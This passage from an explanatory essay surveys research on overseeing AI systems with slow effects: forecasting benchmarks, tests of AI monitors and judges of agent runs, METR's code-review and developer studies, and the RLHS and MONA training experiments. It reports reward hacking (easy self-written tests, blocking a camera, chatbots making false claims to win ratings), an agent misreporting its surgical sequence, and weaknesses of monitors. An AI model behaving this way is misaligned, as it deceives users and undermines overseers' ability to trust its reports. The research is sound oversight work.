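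Individual professionals kept a clearer lead. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. This comparison somewhat overstates their individual skill, since each could see the others' forecasts before answering.

### How soon the questions resolved

The spring questions opened between January and April 2026 and resolved by May, so none required forecasting more than about five months ahead. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares before 15 March.

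ForecastBench can rank a system using questions that resolve even sooner. A system can enter the preliminary ranking once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually after about ten days, and it appears in the main ranking 50 days after it submits its forecasts. Its score can change as more questions resolve, but the first score does not measure how well it predicts next year's events.

Some of an AI forecaster's advantages should last longer than others. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, drops an earlier view that language models were poor forecasters and argues that they can now do in half an hour what would take a person a week. They can look up base rates for nearly every part of a question, where people rely on judgment. Those base rates should help models forecast slow outcomes too, as they do for people.

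But de Neufville describes how Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Finding the right document early is a great advantage when the answer is weeks away, but no document contains the number of customers who will leave next year. The questions in these tournaments are also about public events, while most of what matters about the support policy is in the company's own records. The forecaster would need access to those records.

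The accuracy of human forecasts doesn't fall at one fixed rate as the time horizon grows. It fell much faster for forecasts of border changes than for forecasts of nuclear weapons. AI forecasters may vary in the same way, and some data for testing this already exist. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists probabilities from three AI forecasting companies alongside those of the Metaculus community and, for six events, those of experts. Readers can sort the questions by time horizon, and researchers can score the longer-range ones as they come due.

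### Conditional forecasts

A manager wants a *conditional forecast*, a prediction of what will happen if the company adopts the policy. Most tournament questions don't include such a condition. In November 2026, after talking to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, Alexander put conditional forecasts first in a list of unsolved problems.

The institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question meant. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought the systems were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess how the systems compared with an average smart person. The institute was working on a better test.

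FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts. A manager who buys one should know that a good tournament record comes from answering a different kind of question.

### Why a conditional probability is not a causal effect

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a manager, because a company's reasons for adopting a policy may also affect the outcome. Alexander gives the example of an election in which voters turn to the Democrats because the economy is already bad. A bad economy will then tend to follow Democratic wins even if the party doesn't harm it.

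Suppose half of the support company's years are hard, with many software faults, and half are good. In either kind of year, the new policy raises the chance of heavy customer losses by ten percentage points. The table shows how the overall figures depend on when the company adopts the policy. "Mostly" means adopting it in 80 percent of one kind of year and 20 percent of the other.

| | Heavy losses with the new policy | Heavy losses with the old policy | Difference |
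| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard years | 60% | 50% | +10 |
| Good years | 20% | 10% | +10 |
| All years, adopted mostly in hard ones | 52% | 18% | +34 |
| All years, adopted mostly in good ones | 28% | 42% | −14 |
| All years, adopted by coin toss | 40% | 30% | +10 |

In the third row, four-fifths of the years with the new policy are hard, so the chance of heavy losses is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52 percent. That correctly answers the conditional question, but it makes the policy look more than three times as harmful as it is. In the fourth row, the conditional figures are also correct, but they make a harmful policy look helpful.

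The effect of the policy itself comes from giving each kind of year the same weight under both policies. If z stands for the kind of year, the chance of heavy losses if the company adopts the policy is

the sum over z of P(z) × P(heavy losses | new policy, z)

This gives 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40 percent, as the coin toss does. The method works only if z includes everything that influences both the decision and the losses, and leaves out anything the policy changes. If the forecaster compared only years with the same number of unrepaired faults, its estimate would leave out the harm the manager is worried about.

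Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could make a separate forecast for each combination of factors. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person but feasible for an AI system. At least one company is trying something similar, although Alexander reports that there are no studies of how well it works. Only one combination will actually occur, so most of the forecasts can never be scored. A factor that nobody thought to include can still distort the result.

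The Forecasting Research Institute plans to study the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure its true effect. The game also lets them test forecasts about centuries of consequences in a short time. The real world is harder to predict, but the game could show how much less accurate forecasters are on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and on causal questions than on conditional ones.

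A company may have a better test if it has run randomized trials of price changes, discounts or support policies. It can ask the AI forecaster to predict each trial's effect over a year from what was known at the start. The company already has the results, and the model is unlikely to have seen them if they were never published. Because assignment was random, the difference between the groups is a causal effect. The test would be most useful for proposals that resemble the old trials.

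Alexander's third problem is that AI forecasters have trouble predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI solved one in September. One such miss could be bad luck. But human forecasters had been underestimating AI progress for years, so a company shouldn't count on an AI forecaster to predict what next year's agent will be able to do.

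### Checking the answers against each other

An overseer doesn't have to wait a year to catch some bad forecasts. Related probabilities have to fit together. If A stands for adopting the policy and L for heavy losses, then

P(L) = P(A) × P(L | A) + P(not A) × P(L | not A)

If a forecaster gives the policy a 50 percent chance of adoption and gives the chances of heavy losses in the table's third row, it has to put the overall chance of heavy losses at 35 percent. If it gives 20 percent when the manager asks for the overall chance separately, at least one of its answers is wrong. Similarly, the probability that a customer leaves within two years can't be lower than the probability that the customer leaves within one year.

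De Neufville notes that AI forecasters sometimes misapply probability and are sometimes too confident. People fail these checks too. The long-range forecasters, for example, barely raised their estimates for longer periods. The manager should ask the questions in separate sessions, because a model that can see its earlier answers can make the later ones match. Passing is only weak evidence of accuracy, because a forecaster that answered 35 percent to every question about heavy losses would pass the first check but be useless for choosing a policy.

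### Judging research proposals

Choosing which research to fund also requires judging long-term consequences, and language models have done poorly at one version of this task. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred.

A language model wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53 percent of the time. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from misreading a proposal. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and for which a researcher was strongly confident in their preference after the discussion.

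The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference in 60 percent of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. Baig and colleagues made that estimate by drawing a score for each proposal from researchers outside the discussion that had produced the label, so the two scores in a pair often came from different people. In the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent.

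With so few pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Random guessing would match at least 55 of the 92 preferences about one time in 26, and Fable 5 was the best of several models, so its small lead over chance may be partly luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

These scores measure agreement with expert opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better, so the models may have poor judgment, or the experts may share a mistaken view of what makes good research. In the Hodgkin's disease study, a model that predicted survival well would often have disagreed with the doctors.

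Models did much better in a test that used real results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave people and models eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data. The person or model decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI agent wrote the code and reported the results. The researchers recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. To reach the same score, the experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. The model's average run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

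The two tests also differ in feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks for their quick feedback, so a model that picked a bad experiment saw the result and could try another. The models in TASTE had to choose between written plans without trying either. The manager's decision on the support policy is closer to TASTE, because nobody will know how many customers the policy drives away until long after the decision.

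Someone could test whether the models or the experts have better judgment by funding both proposals in some of the TASTE pairs and comparing what the projects produce. But the most important results of a research project may take years to appear.

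## Tests of people and models as judges of long agent runs

An overseer often has a record of what an agent did as well as a written proposal. Suppose the support company's agent spends a night reorganizing the help desk and, somewhere in 400 steps, removes the rule that sends repeated faults to an engineer. The manager has to notice that step, which takes careful reading, and then judge whether it will drive customers away next year, which takes foresight. Most tests of people and models as judges of agents' work measure reading. Researchers can test that as soon as they have an answer key, but to test foresight they have to wait for the consequences or find old cases whose consequences they know.

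### Finding the decision a user would object to

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgentMonBench, a test for AI monitors, which are language models that read a coding agent's work and point out decisions a person should check. The test has three parts, each with 100 examples.

For SpecGAP, the researchers deleted about five requirements from the description of a software project and left the code unchanged. The monitor has to find the choices in the code that the shortened description no longer specifies, such as how an exam program scores unanswered questions. For SilentSwap, they kept the description but made five small changes to the code that contradict the description while still passing all the project's own tests. For example, the exam program might accept answers that are only similar to the correct one.

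FeedbackTrace is the test closest to an overseer's job. It uses real sessions in which a person working with a coding agent eventually objected to one of the agent's decisions. The researchers cut each record just before the objection. The monitor reads the rest and must name the one decision that the user most needs to confirm, explain its practical effect and cite the evidence. In one example, an agent cleaning up after a session deletes saved data that the user wanted to keep.

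Two language models graded the monitors' answers against reference answers that people had reviewed. For SpecGAP, they used the F1 score. If P is the share of a monitor's findings that are right and R is the share of the deleted requirements that it finds, then

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

A monitor can't get a high F1 score by listing everything, which lowers precision, or by reporting only the most obvious problem, which lowers recall.

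| Part | How monitors earned points | Best average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SpecGAP | F1 for finding the deleted requirements | 0.56 |
| SilentSwap | 1 for explaining all five changes, 0.5 for four | 0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace | 1 for naming the right decision, 0.5 for a partial match | 0.52 |

The best monitor, GLM-5.3, scored 0.52 on FeedbackTrace. A long session contains many decisions, so this is probably far better than guessing, but a user who relied on the monitor would still miss about half of what mattered. GLM-5.3 had help from a program that groups an agent's actions by task and links each one to its source. Across the eight monitors, the program raised the average score from 0.42 to 0.47.

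The monitors' main problem was identifying the relevant events. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of three monitors, and in every FeedbackTrace failure those events were in the text the monitor had received. Longer sessions seemed to make this harder. When the same three monitors read the plain records, they cited a correct piece of evidence in 67 percent of the shortest third of sessions and 42 percent of the longest third. The researchers ran all eight monitors with step-by-step reasoning off or set to low, so the same models might do better with more reasoning.

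In a separate test, the three monitors had to decide whether each of 100 sessions contained any decision worth raising with the user. Half of the sessions did. The table shows how often each monitor raised an alarm, with the helper program's results in brackets.

| Monitor | Alarm when the user should check something | Alarm when there was nothing to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% (94%) | 88% (84%) |
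| Kimi K3 | 50% (58%) | 40% (30%) |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% (54%) | 36% (16%) |

Without the program, none of the three could tell the two kinds of session apart well. Even the best result would be hard to use if problems were rare. If ten of every 100 sessions contained a decision the user should check, GLM-5.3 with the program would correctly flag about five of them, miss the other five, and falsely flag about 14 of the remaining sessions.

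FeedbackTrace measures how well a monitor reads the record in light of what the user has asked for, rather than its foresight. Although the user's objection comes after the decision, the researchers told the monitors that every session contained a decision the user later objected to, and told them not to predict the user's next message. They also left out objections that depended on essential information nobody had beforehand. The test has no cases in which the user was satisfied that day and discovered the harm months later. The researchers also didn't test people as monitors, so the scores aren't enough to decide whether an overseer should defer to a model.

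### Runs that only look successful

Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, tested whether language models can tell if a long piece of computer work did what the user asked. They had people write pairs of similar instructions, carry out both and record the screen. Then they swapped the recordings, so that each instruction came with competent work on a slightly different task. In one case the instruction was to make a logo with a triangle, but the person in the recording drew a pentagon, then recoloured and exported it exactly as requested.

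After review, the collection had 523 successful combinations and 850 failed ones, with a median of 121 steps. Eleven models served as judges. The table covers the 528 hardest combinations, on which three other models had given the wrong verdict at least a quarter of the time. A judge "with tools" could open screenshots and search the record freely, while a "direct" judge received a fixed version of the whole record at once. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two middle columns, so a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50 percent.

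| Judge | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5, direct | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, direct | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, with tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |

Two judges with similar balanced accuracy can suit different jobs. GPT-5.5 with tools wrongly rejected 28 percent of the good runs, which is tolerable if someone can easily recheck the rejected runs. Qwen rarely rejected good runs when it judged directly, but accepted 38 percent of the failed runs, which would be dangerous if the agent were moving money.

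Work that looks finished may still be wrong. When Lù and colleagues hid the instructions from Qwen 3.6 27B, it called 98.9 percent of the runs successful, whether or not they matched the instruction. An overseer who reads an agent's report without going back to the original request could easily make the same mistake.

The judges had most trouble with harmful side effects, where the person followed the instruction but also did something costly or risky that it didn't ask for. In one recording, the person posted an update to a Slack channel for the whole staff, and Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run. The best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools, rejected the run and correctly named the side effect as the reason in only 24 percent of these cases.

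GPT-5.5 still rejected many of the other 76 percent. On the hard combinations, it accepted about 30 of the 301 failed runs, and 107 of the 301 involved side effects. Even if all 30 accepted runs were among those 107, it rejected about 77 of them, or 72 percent. It must often have rejected a run but named the wrong kind of problem. Naming the right one matters because the remedies differ. If an agent has misread an instruction, someone can usually correct a file, but a message to the whole staff may already have had consequences.

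This is mainly a test of reading, though deciding that an unrequested message is harmful takes some thought about consequences. The reviewers labelled the side effects using the recordings and a set of definitions, without measuring any later harm. Because people made all the recordings, the test also gives little evidence about failures more typical of agents, such as endless loops or gradual drift from the goal. The researchers did not compare the models with human judges.

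Real runs can be far longer than the ones in these tests. The average FeedbackTrace session has about 54,000 tokens, the chunks of text that language models process. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an AI agent worked on a machine-learning paper, handed out work to other agents 79 times and generated about 13 million tokens. Reading it all would take about 650 hours, assuming three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute.

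Nobody can read a run like that in full, so a person has to rely on a model to choose which parts to look at. Transect, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute, uses language models to label the stages of a run and links each label to the original text. It can also have several models label the same passage. Pilditch and colleagues warn that agreement between models doesn't show that the labels are right, since checking them usually takes an expert's judgment.

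### Physicians and models on the same patients

*Seeing Is Not Acting* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that physicians did better than the average model on WARD, a test built from the hospital records of 40 cases. The test has 240 checkpoints at which new information, such as a biopsy result, called for a decision. At each one, the test-taker sees only the record up to that moment and must pick out the relevant evidence, describe the patient's condition, propose the next actions and decide whether to investigate further, treat, wait or discharge the patient.

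The researchers compared three physicians with nine models on 50 of the checkpoints. The scores are F1 scores, given as percentages.

| Task | Physicians' average | Models' average | Physicians' lead, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linking evidence to conclusions and actions | 21.6 | 11.9 | 9.7 |
| Describing the patient's condition | 28.2 | 14.7 | 13.4 |
| Proposing the next actions | 35.0 | 15.8 | 19.2 |

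The physicians' lead on next actions is plausibly between about 15 and 24 points, so it is unlikely to be luck. All the scores look low, partly because incomplete answers earned nothing. For instance, if the reference answer was to continue chemotherapy after checking blood counts, kidney function, liver function and symptoms, an answer that mentioned only the blood counts got no credit.

Comparing physicians with the average model also understates what a hospital could get from models, because it can choose the best one. Over all 240 checkpoints, GPT-5.6 SOL scored 27.9 on the patient's condition, almost the same as the physicians' average on their 50 checkpoints. On next actions, the best model scored 25.0, below each of the three physicians, who ranged from 27.4 to 43.2. These comparisons are rough because the models and physicians had different sets of checkpoints.

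GPT-4o drafted WARD's reference answers, and a panel of 20 physicians reviewed and approved them using what was in the record at each checkpoint. Like the TASTE comparison of research proposals, WARD measures agreement with experts, which probably favours people with the same training. The researchers didn't score anyone on how the patients fared, so a test-taker who proposed an unusual treatment that would have worked better could have lost points for it.

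Judging slow effects includes knowing when to wait, and the models were better at choosing to wait than at identifying what they were waiting for. The best model chose correctly between investigating, treating, waiting and discharging 72 percent of the time, while always choosing to investigate would have been right at 42 percent of the checkpoints. But the best F1 score for listing the unresolved problems was only 23 percent. Similarly, a model might sensibly advise the support manager to delay the new policy without identifying which result would settle the question.

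In another part of WARD, the models managed simulated care themselves. GPT-5.6 Terra operated on a patient before reading the biopsy report, then wrote that the operation had followed a confirmed diagnosis of cancer. The times of the actions revealed the error, but an overseer who read only the agent's account would have approved the order of events.

### Code that passes its tests

Software developers can quickly judge an agent's work by running automatic tests on the code. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, studied how often people who maintain software would reject code that passes such tests. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written in attempts to fix real problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. The maintainers didn't know whether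 a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted it or asked for revisions, and gave their reasons.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and that the projects had accepted years before. They accepted only 68 percent of these, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by that figure. A model with 34 percent of its changes accepted, for example, received a score of 50 percent. After this adjustment, the agents' success rate was about 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when judged by the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

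Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. In an earlier comparison, *Research Update* (2025), METR's own staff reviewed agents' work on 18 larger tasks. They often found working code that a project couldn't use as it stood because of formatting, missing tests or poor quality.

Automatic tests can also make the opposite mistake and reject good changes. According to OpenAI, some tests are too strict because a developer wrote them to check one solution. METR found little of this in its sample. The maintainers looked at rejected changes for 27 problems, and the tests had wrongly rejected a good change for only one. Other samples may contain more of these errors, and Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* now labels that benchmark flawed.

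The agents in the maintainers' study had one attempt each, while a human developer can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the 24-point gap may not apply to current agents. A test suite that checks only whether the code works will still miss problems that no test covers.

Code review involves more foresight than the AgentHorizon task. A maintainer who rejects a working but tangled change is partly predicting that it will be hard to repair or extend later. But METR compared the maintainers' verdicts with test results, not with later repairs. The maintainers also rejected about 15 of the 47 human-written changes that earlier reviewers had accepted. They may have been noticing real faults, applying newer standards or disagreeing about taste, and the verdicts alone don't show which.

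### Developers' judgment of their own speed

People can misjudge the effect of AI even on work they have just done themselves. In a randomized trial in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list tasks from their own projects, then randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for. The developers took 19 percent longer on those tasks. As Dubach (2026) notes, they believed AI had made them 20 percent faster.

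The developers knew how long each task had taken but not how long it would have taken without AI, so finishing it didn't correct their belief. The support manager will have the same difficulty at the end of the year, unless the company keeps some customers on the old policy. People may learn every outcome on the job and still not learn what an action changed.

AI may no longer slow developers down as it did in the first trial. A second experiment, which began in August 2025, included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI, and the 47 new ones finished them 4 percent faster. For both groups, the plausible range runs from a substantial speedup to a 9 percent slowdown.

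METR thinks the real speedup was probably larger, because the experiment missed the people and tasks that would have gained most from AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long a task had taken. The optimists who stayed away may have been right about their own speed, since the experiment has no data on them.

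Companies should expect this gap when they test their own overseers. If managers can choose which decisions to make without an AI forecaster, they'll probably keep the forecaster for the cases where they think it helps most, which will skew the comparison. The company would have to choose at random which decisions are made with the forecaster and which without, and make sure that people complete both kinds.

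### Comparing a reviewer's verdict with later results

A company could test how well code reviewers predict faults by having each one estimate the probability that a change will need repair within six months. It would then record which changes needed repair and compare the reviewers' Brier scores with those of an AI forecaster that had read the same code. Rejected changes, like blocked actions, would have no results unless the company accepted a random sample of those in which a fault would do little damage.

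Researchers could get results faster by studying old code changes. The 47 human-written changes in METR's study have been part of their projects for years, so researchers could check whether the ones the maintainers rejected needed more repairs than the rest. However, the sample is too small to reveal a modest difference. If 6 of the 15 rejected changes had needed repair, compared with 6 of the 32 accepted ones, the difference could easily be due to chance. A larger study of this kind could inexpensively test human reviewers who don't know the code. It would be less suitable for testing language models, which may have seen a public project's later history in training.

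Repair counts can mislead because developers find more faults in code that people use heavily. A good change to a popular feature may need more repairs than a bad change to a feature nobody uses. A company could compare AI-written work with human work fairly by randomly assigning each task to a person or an agent.

A test could also measure some of the later maintenance work without a long wait. Developers could add the same new feature to two versions of a program, one written by an agent and one by a person, without knowing which is which. If the feature takes twice as long to add to one version, that version will probably take more work to maintain. This comparison could check a reviewer's prediction within days, but it wouldn't reveal a fault that appears only after a year of real use.

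## Training experiments on foresight and hindsight feedback

Developers often train agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries many actions, receives a number called a reward for each, and gradually takes the higher-reward actions more often. When the reward comes from people's ratings, directly or through a reward model, the raters' mistakes about the future also affect what the program learns.

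If the support manager wrongly believes that quick closure keeps customers, an agent trained on the manager's ratings will learn to propose quick closure. It may also learn to describe its proposals in whatever way makes the manager most hopeful about them. Both would be *reward hacking*, behaviour that earns a high score in training but isn't what the designers wanted.

Two remedies proposed in 2025 seem to contradict each other. A Princeton team showed raters the likely consequences before asking for a rating, while a Google DeepMind team kept real consequences out of the reward.

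### Foresight value and hindsight value

The Princeton team, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied chatbots that give advice. A person talks to the chatbot and then acts on what it said. The person's *utility* is the total value of what happens afterwards, with later effects counting for somewhat less. A rating at the end of the conversation comes before any of this, so the person has to predict the utility. The prediction is the *foresight value*:

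foresight value = the average of EU(s, z) over the states s that the person thinks likely

Here s is the state of the world, such as which televisions in a shop have 8K resolution, and z is the person's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is the utility to expect if the world is in state s and the person acts on z. The *hindsight value* takes the average over different states:

hindsight value = the average of EU(s, z) over the states s that a simulator thinks likely

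The person's state of mind z appears in both the foresight and hindsight values because it determines what the person buys. In the foresight value, z also determines which states the person thinks likely, and the chatbot's words have just influenced z. The simulator can be a language model, and developers can leave the conversation out of its input.

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television. Buying a suitable one is worth 1 and buying an unsuitable one is worth −1. If the customer believes with probability b that a television has 8K, the foresight value of buying it is b − (1 − b), or 2b − 1. If the chatbot falsely assures the customer that it has 8K, and this raises b from 0.5 to 0.95, the foresight value rises from 0 to 0.9. The hindsight value is 2p − 1, where p is the simulator's probability that the television has 8K. The assurance doesn't change p, so under hindsight feedback the chatbot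 can get a better rating only by steering the customer to a different television.

The simulator helps even if it is often wrong. If it reports the wrong result at random in 20 percent of cases, suitable televisions earn 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, and unsuitable ones earn −0.6. The gap is smaller than with a perfect simulator, but suitable televisions still earn more on average, as they would at any random error rate below one half.

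Errors that all go in the same direction are more dangerous, because the AI can learn to choose actions that the simulator overrates. If the simulator always predicts that customers stay when tickets close quickly, the AI will learn to close tickets quickly. This can happen even though, as Liang and colleagues point out, the AI has no incentive to distort the simulator's predictions, because its messages can't affect them.

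The simulation also has to cover enough time. Liang and colleagues show that if each period counts γ times as much as the one before, and the simulation covers N periods after the first, the effects it leaves out amount to at most γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between two chatbots. If a month counts 95 percent as much as the month before, that limit is 81 percent for a three-month simulation and 15 percent for a three-year one. These are worst cases, and they assume that the simulated part is accurate. But a simulation that stopped after a few weeks could easily miss most of the harm from the support policy.

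### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

Liang and colleagues tested the idea on chatbots that advised people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each customer had three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all these details, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and sometimes also wanted the lowest price.

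The researchers scored each choice by its "true utility". Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. For a suitable purchase, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, if the suitable televisions cost $1,475 and $1,807, buying the cheaper one scored 1 and the more expensive one 0.82.

The chatbots were two small language models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, rated the service and simulated the outcomes, so most of the raters were not people. For each of the three subjects, the researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons, in which a simulated customer said which of two chatbots had given better service. With ordinary feedback, the customer judged from the conversations alone, while with "partial hindsight" the customer first learned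 whether the chosen product met the requirement.

The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B after trial-and-error training. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

| What the simulated rater knew | Average satisfaction | Average true utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Also an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Also an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

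Under ordinary feedback, satisfaction rose steadily during training while true utility fell. Since −1 is the only negative score, an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. Almost all of them were very satisfied with the service. One chatbot trained this way told a customer that all three televisions could play 3D films. The list didn't show whether the cheapest one could, and the customer bought that one.

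Using the chatbot's own model as the simulator worked nearly as well as using the larger one, which supports the claim that the simulator needn't be very good. However, a true utility of 0.18 is low, since a customer who ignored the chatbot and bought nothing would have scored 0.

Ordinary feedback did more damage in trial-and-error training, where the chatbot had more opportunity to exploit the ratings because it kept producing new answers and earning rewards for them. When the researchers instead fitted it to a fixed set of comparisons, true utility fell only to −0.51. For the restaurant and course chatbots, as for the shopping ones, ordinary feedback raised satisfaction but lowered true utility, while hindsight feedback improved true utility.

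Training the models only on shopping also affected how well they did on other subjects. On questions that test whether a model can recognize a made-up answer, Llama-3-8B's accuracy was 57 percent before training, 50 percent after training with ordinary feedback, and 58 percent after training with hindsight feedback.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop online with a chatbot. Half used a chatbot trained on ordinary feedback, and half used one trained on hindsight feedback. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after finding out whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the item.

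| | Ordinary feedback | Hindsight feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most to an overseer. People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought, so a company that collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

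The evidence for using a language model in place of human raters is weaker. In all ten shopping scenarios, the model picked the same chatbot as the majority of 30 people, but this could happen even if the true rate of agreement were only about 70 percent.

The tasks in these experiments were also much easier than judging a slow effect. Customers asked about facts that were already settled, such as whether a television had 8K resolution, and the chatbot had access to the answers. The human shoppers learned the outcome within about five minutes. Simulating the support policy would mean predicting what 40,000 subscribers will do over a year, and Liang and colleagues expect that processes with many stages will need more elaborate simulations. Their results are strong evidence that immediate ratings can reward false claims, but they only weakly support the idea that a simulated year would be accurate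 enough to correct a manager's forecast.

Partial hindsight also failed to expose one kind of bad advice. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model, which had adjustable racks, so the simulated outcome gave no cause for complaint. A manager who saw a simulated year under the new support policy, but not one under the old policy, could be misled in the same way.

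### Rewarding one step at a time

The Google DeepMind team studied agents that take several steps, where an early step can affect how people measure the later ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action for rewards that arrive later, which is how a chess program learns to sacrifice a piece. An agent can learn to prepare a reward hack several steps ahead in the same way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. (The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".) In a situation s, they train the agent to choose the action a that gives the highest value of

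r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's *approval*, a forecast of how useful the action will be for everything that comes later. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what the action led to, and rewards from later steps don't count towards it.

Suppose the support agent first decides who will receive a satisfaction survey, then runs the help desk for a month. Surveying everyone gets an approval of 0.6 and leads to a satisfaction score of 0.5. Surveying only customers who received a credit gets an approval of 0.4, because it looks slightly odd, but leads to a score of 0.9. Ordinary training adds the two numbers, so the agent learns to choose the biased survey, which totals 1.3, over the honest one, which totals 1.1. MONA rewards the choice of survey with its approval alone, so the agent learns to survey everyone. The manager doesn't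 need to recognize the agent's plan for this to work, as long as he or she rates its first step a little lower.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current step, for instance by making a proposal sound better than it is. MONA therefore does not prevent the flattery that Liang and colleagues found in their shopping chatbots.

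### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the ten tests covered the problem well. The reward for the program depended mainly on how many of the ten tests it passed.

This meant an agent could get a high reward for a bad program by writing easy tests. For example, one problem was to decide whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. If all ten tests used triangles that do, a program that always answered "true" would pass. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote correct but very easy tests and got high rewards, but their programs did badly on separate, thorough tests that the agents never saw.

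Agents trained with MONA got the same ratings, and the only difference was that the program's reward no longer counted towards the tests. These agents earned less reward in training, but their programs did better on the separate tests. The approval was incomplete and did not reward thorough tests, so removing the reward for easy tests was apparently enough to produce the improvement.

MONA couldn't close a loophole within a single step. When writing the program, an agent could list the expected answer to each test. A separate, small penalty for long programs made this less attractive.

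The other experiment used a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole in one corner and a camera pointed at the hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each move. The designers wanted it to push in only one box, and the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. But the agent could block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole undetected, and then push in the first.

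Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a policy that did the task as intended. An agent that considered only its next step pushed in one box and stopped, while agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes, agents could plan further ahead before they started blocking it. MONA also corrected an agent that had already learned to block the camera on every attempt, in about as many training steps as it took to teach the right behaviour from scratch.

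The researchers then added random errors to the overseer's forecasts. The method worsened gradually as the errors grew. The agent that looked only one step ahead did the task less reliably, and agents needed to plan somewhat further ahead to do it well. Even with large errors, there was still a planning range long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to learn to block the camera. But with typical errors of 0.9, almost as large as the reward for a box, short-sighted agents blocked the camera more often than agents with no approval at all.

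This is encouraging for overseers whose forecasts are noisy but unbiased. It is weaker evidence about overseers who share a mistaken belief, because the added errors averaged zero. A manager who always overrates quick closure teaches the agent the same wrong lesson every time, and looking only one step ahead won't correct it.

### Replacing perfect approval with a learned forecast

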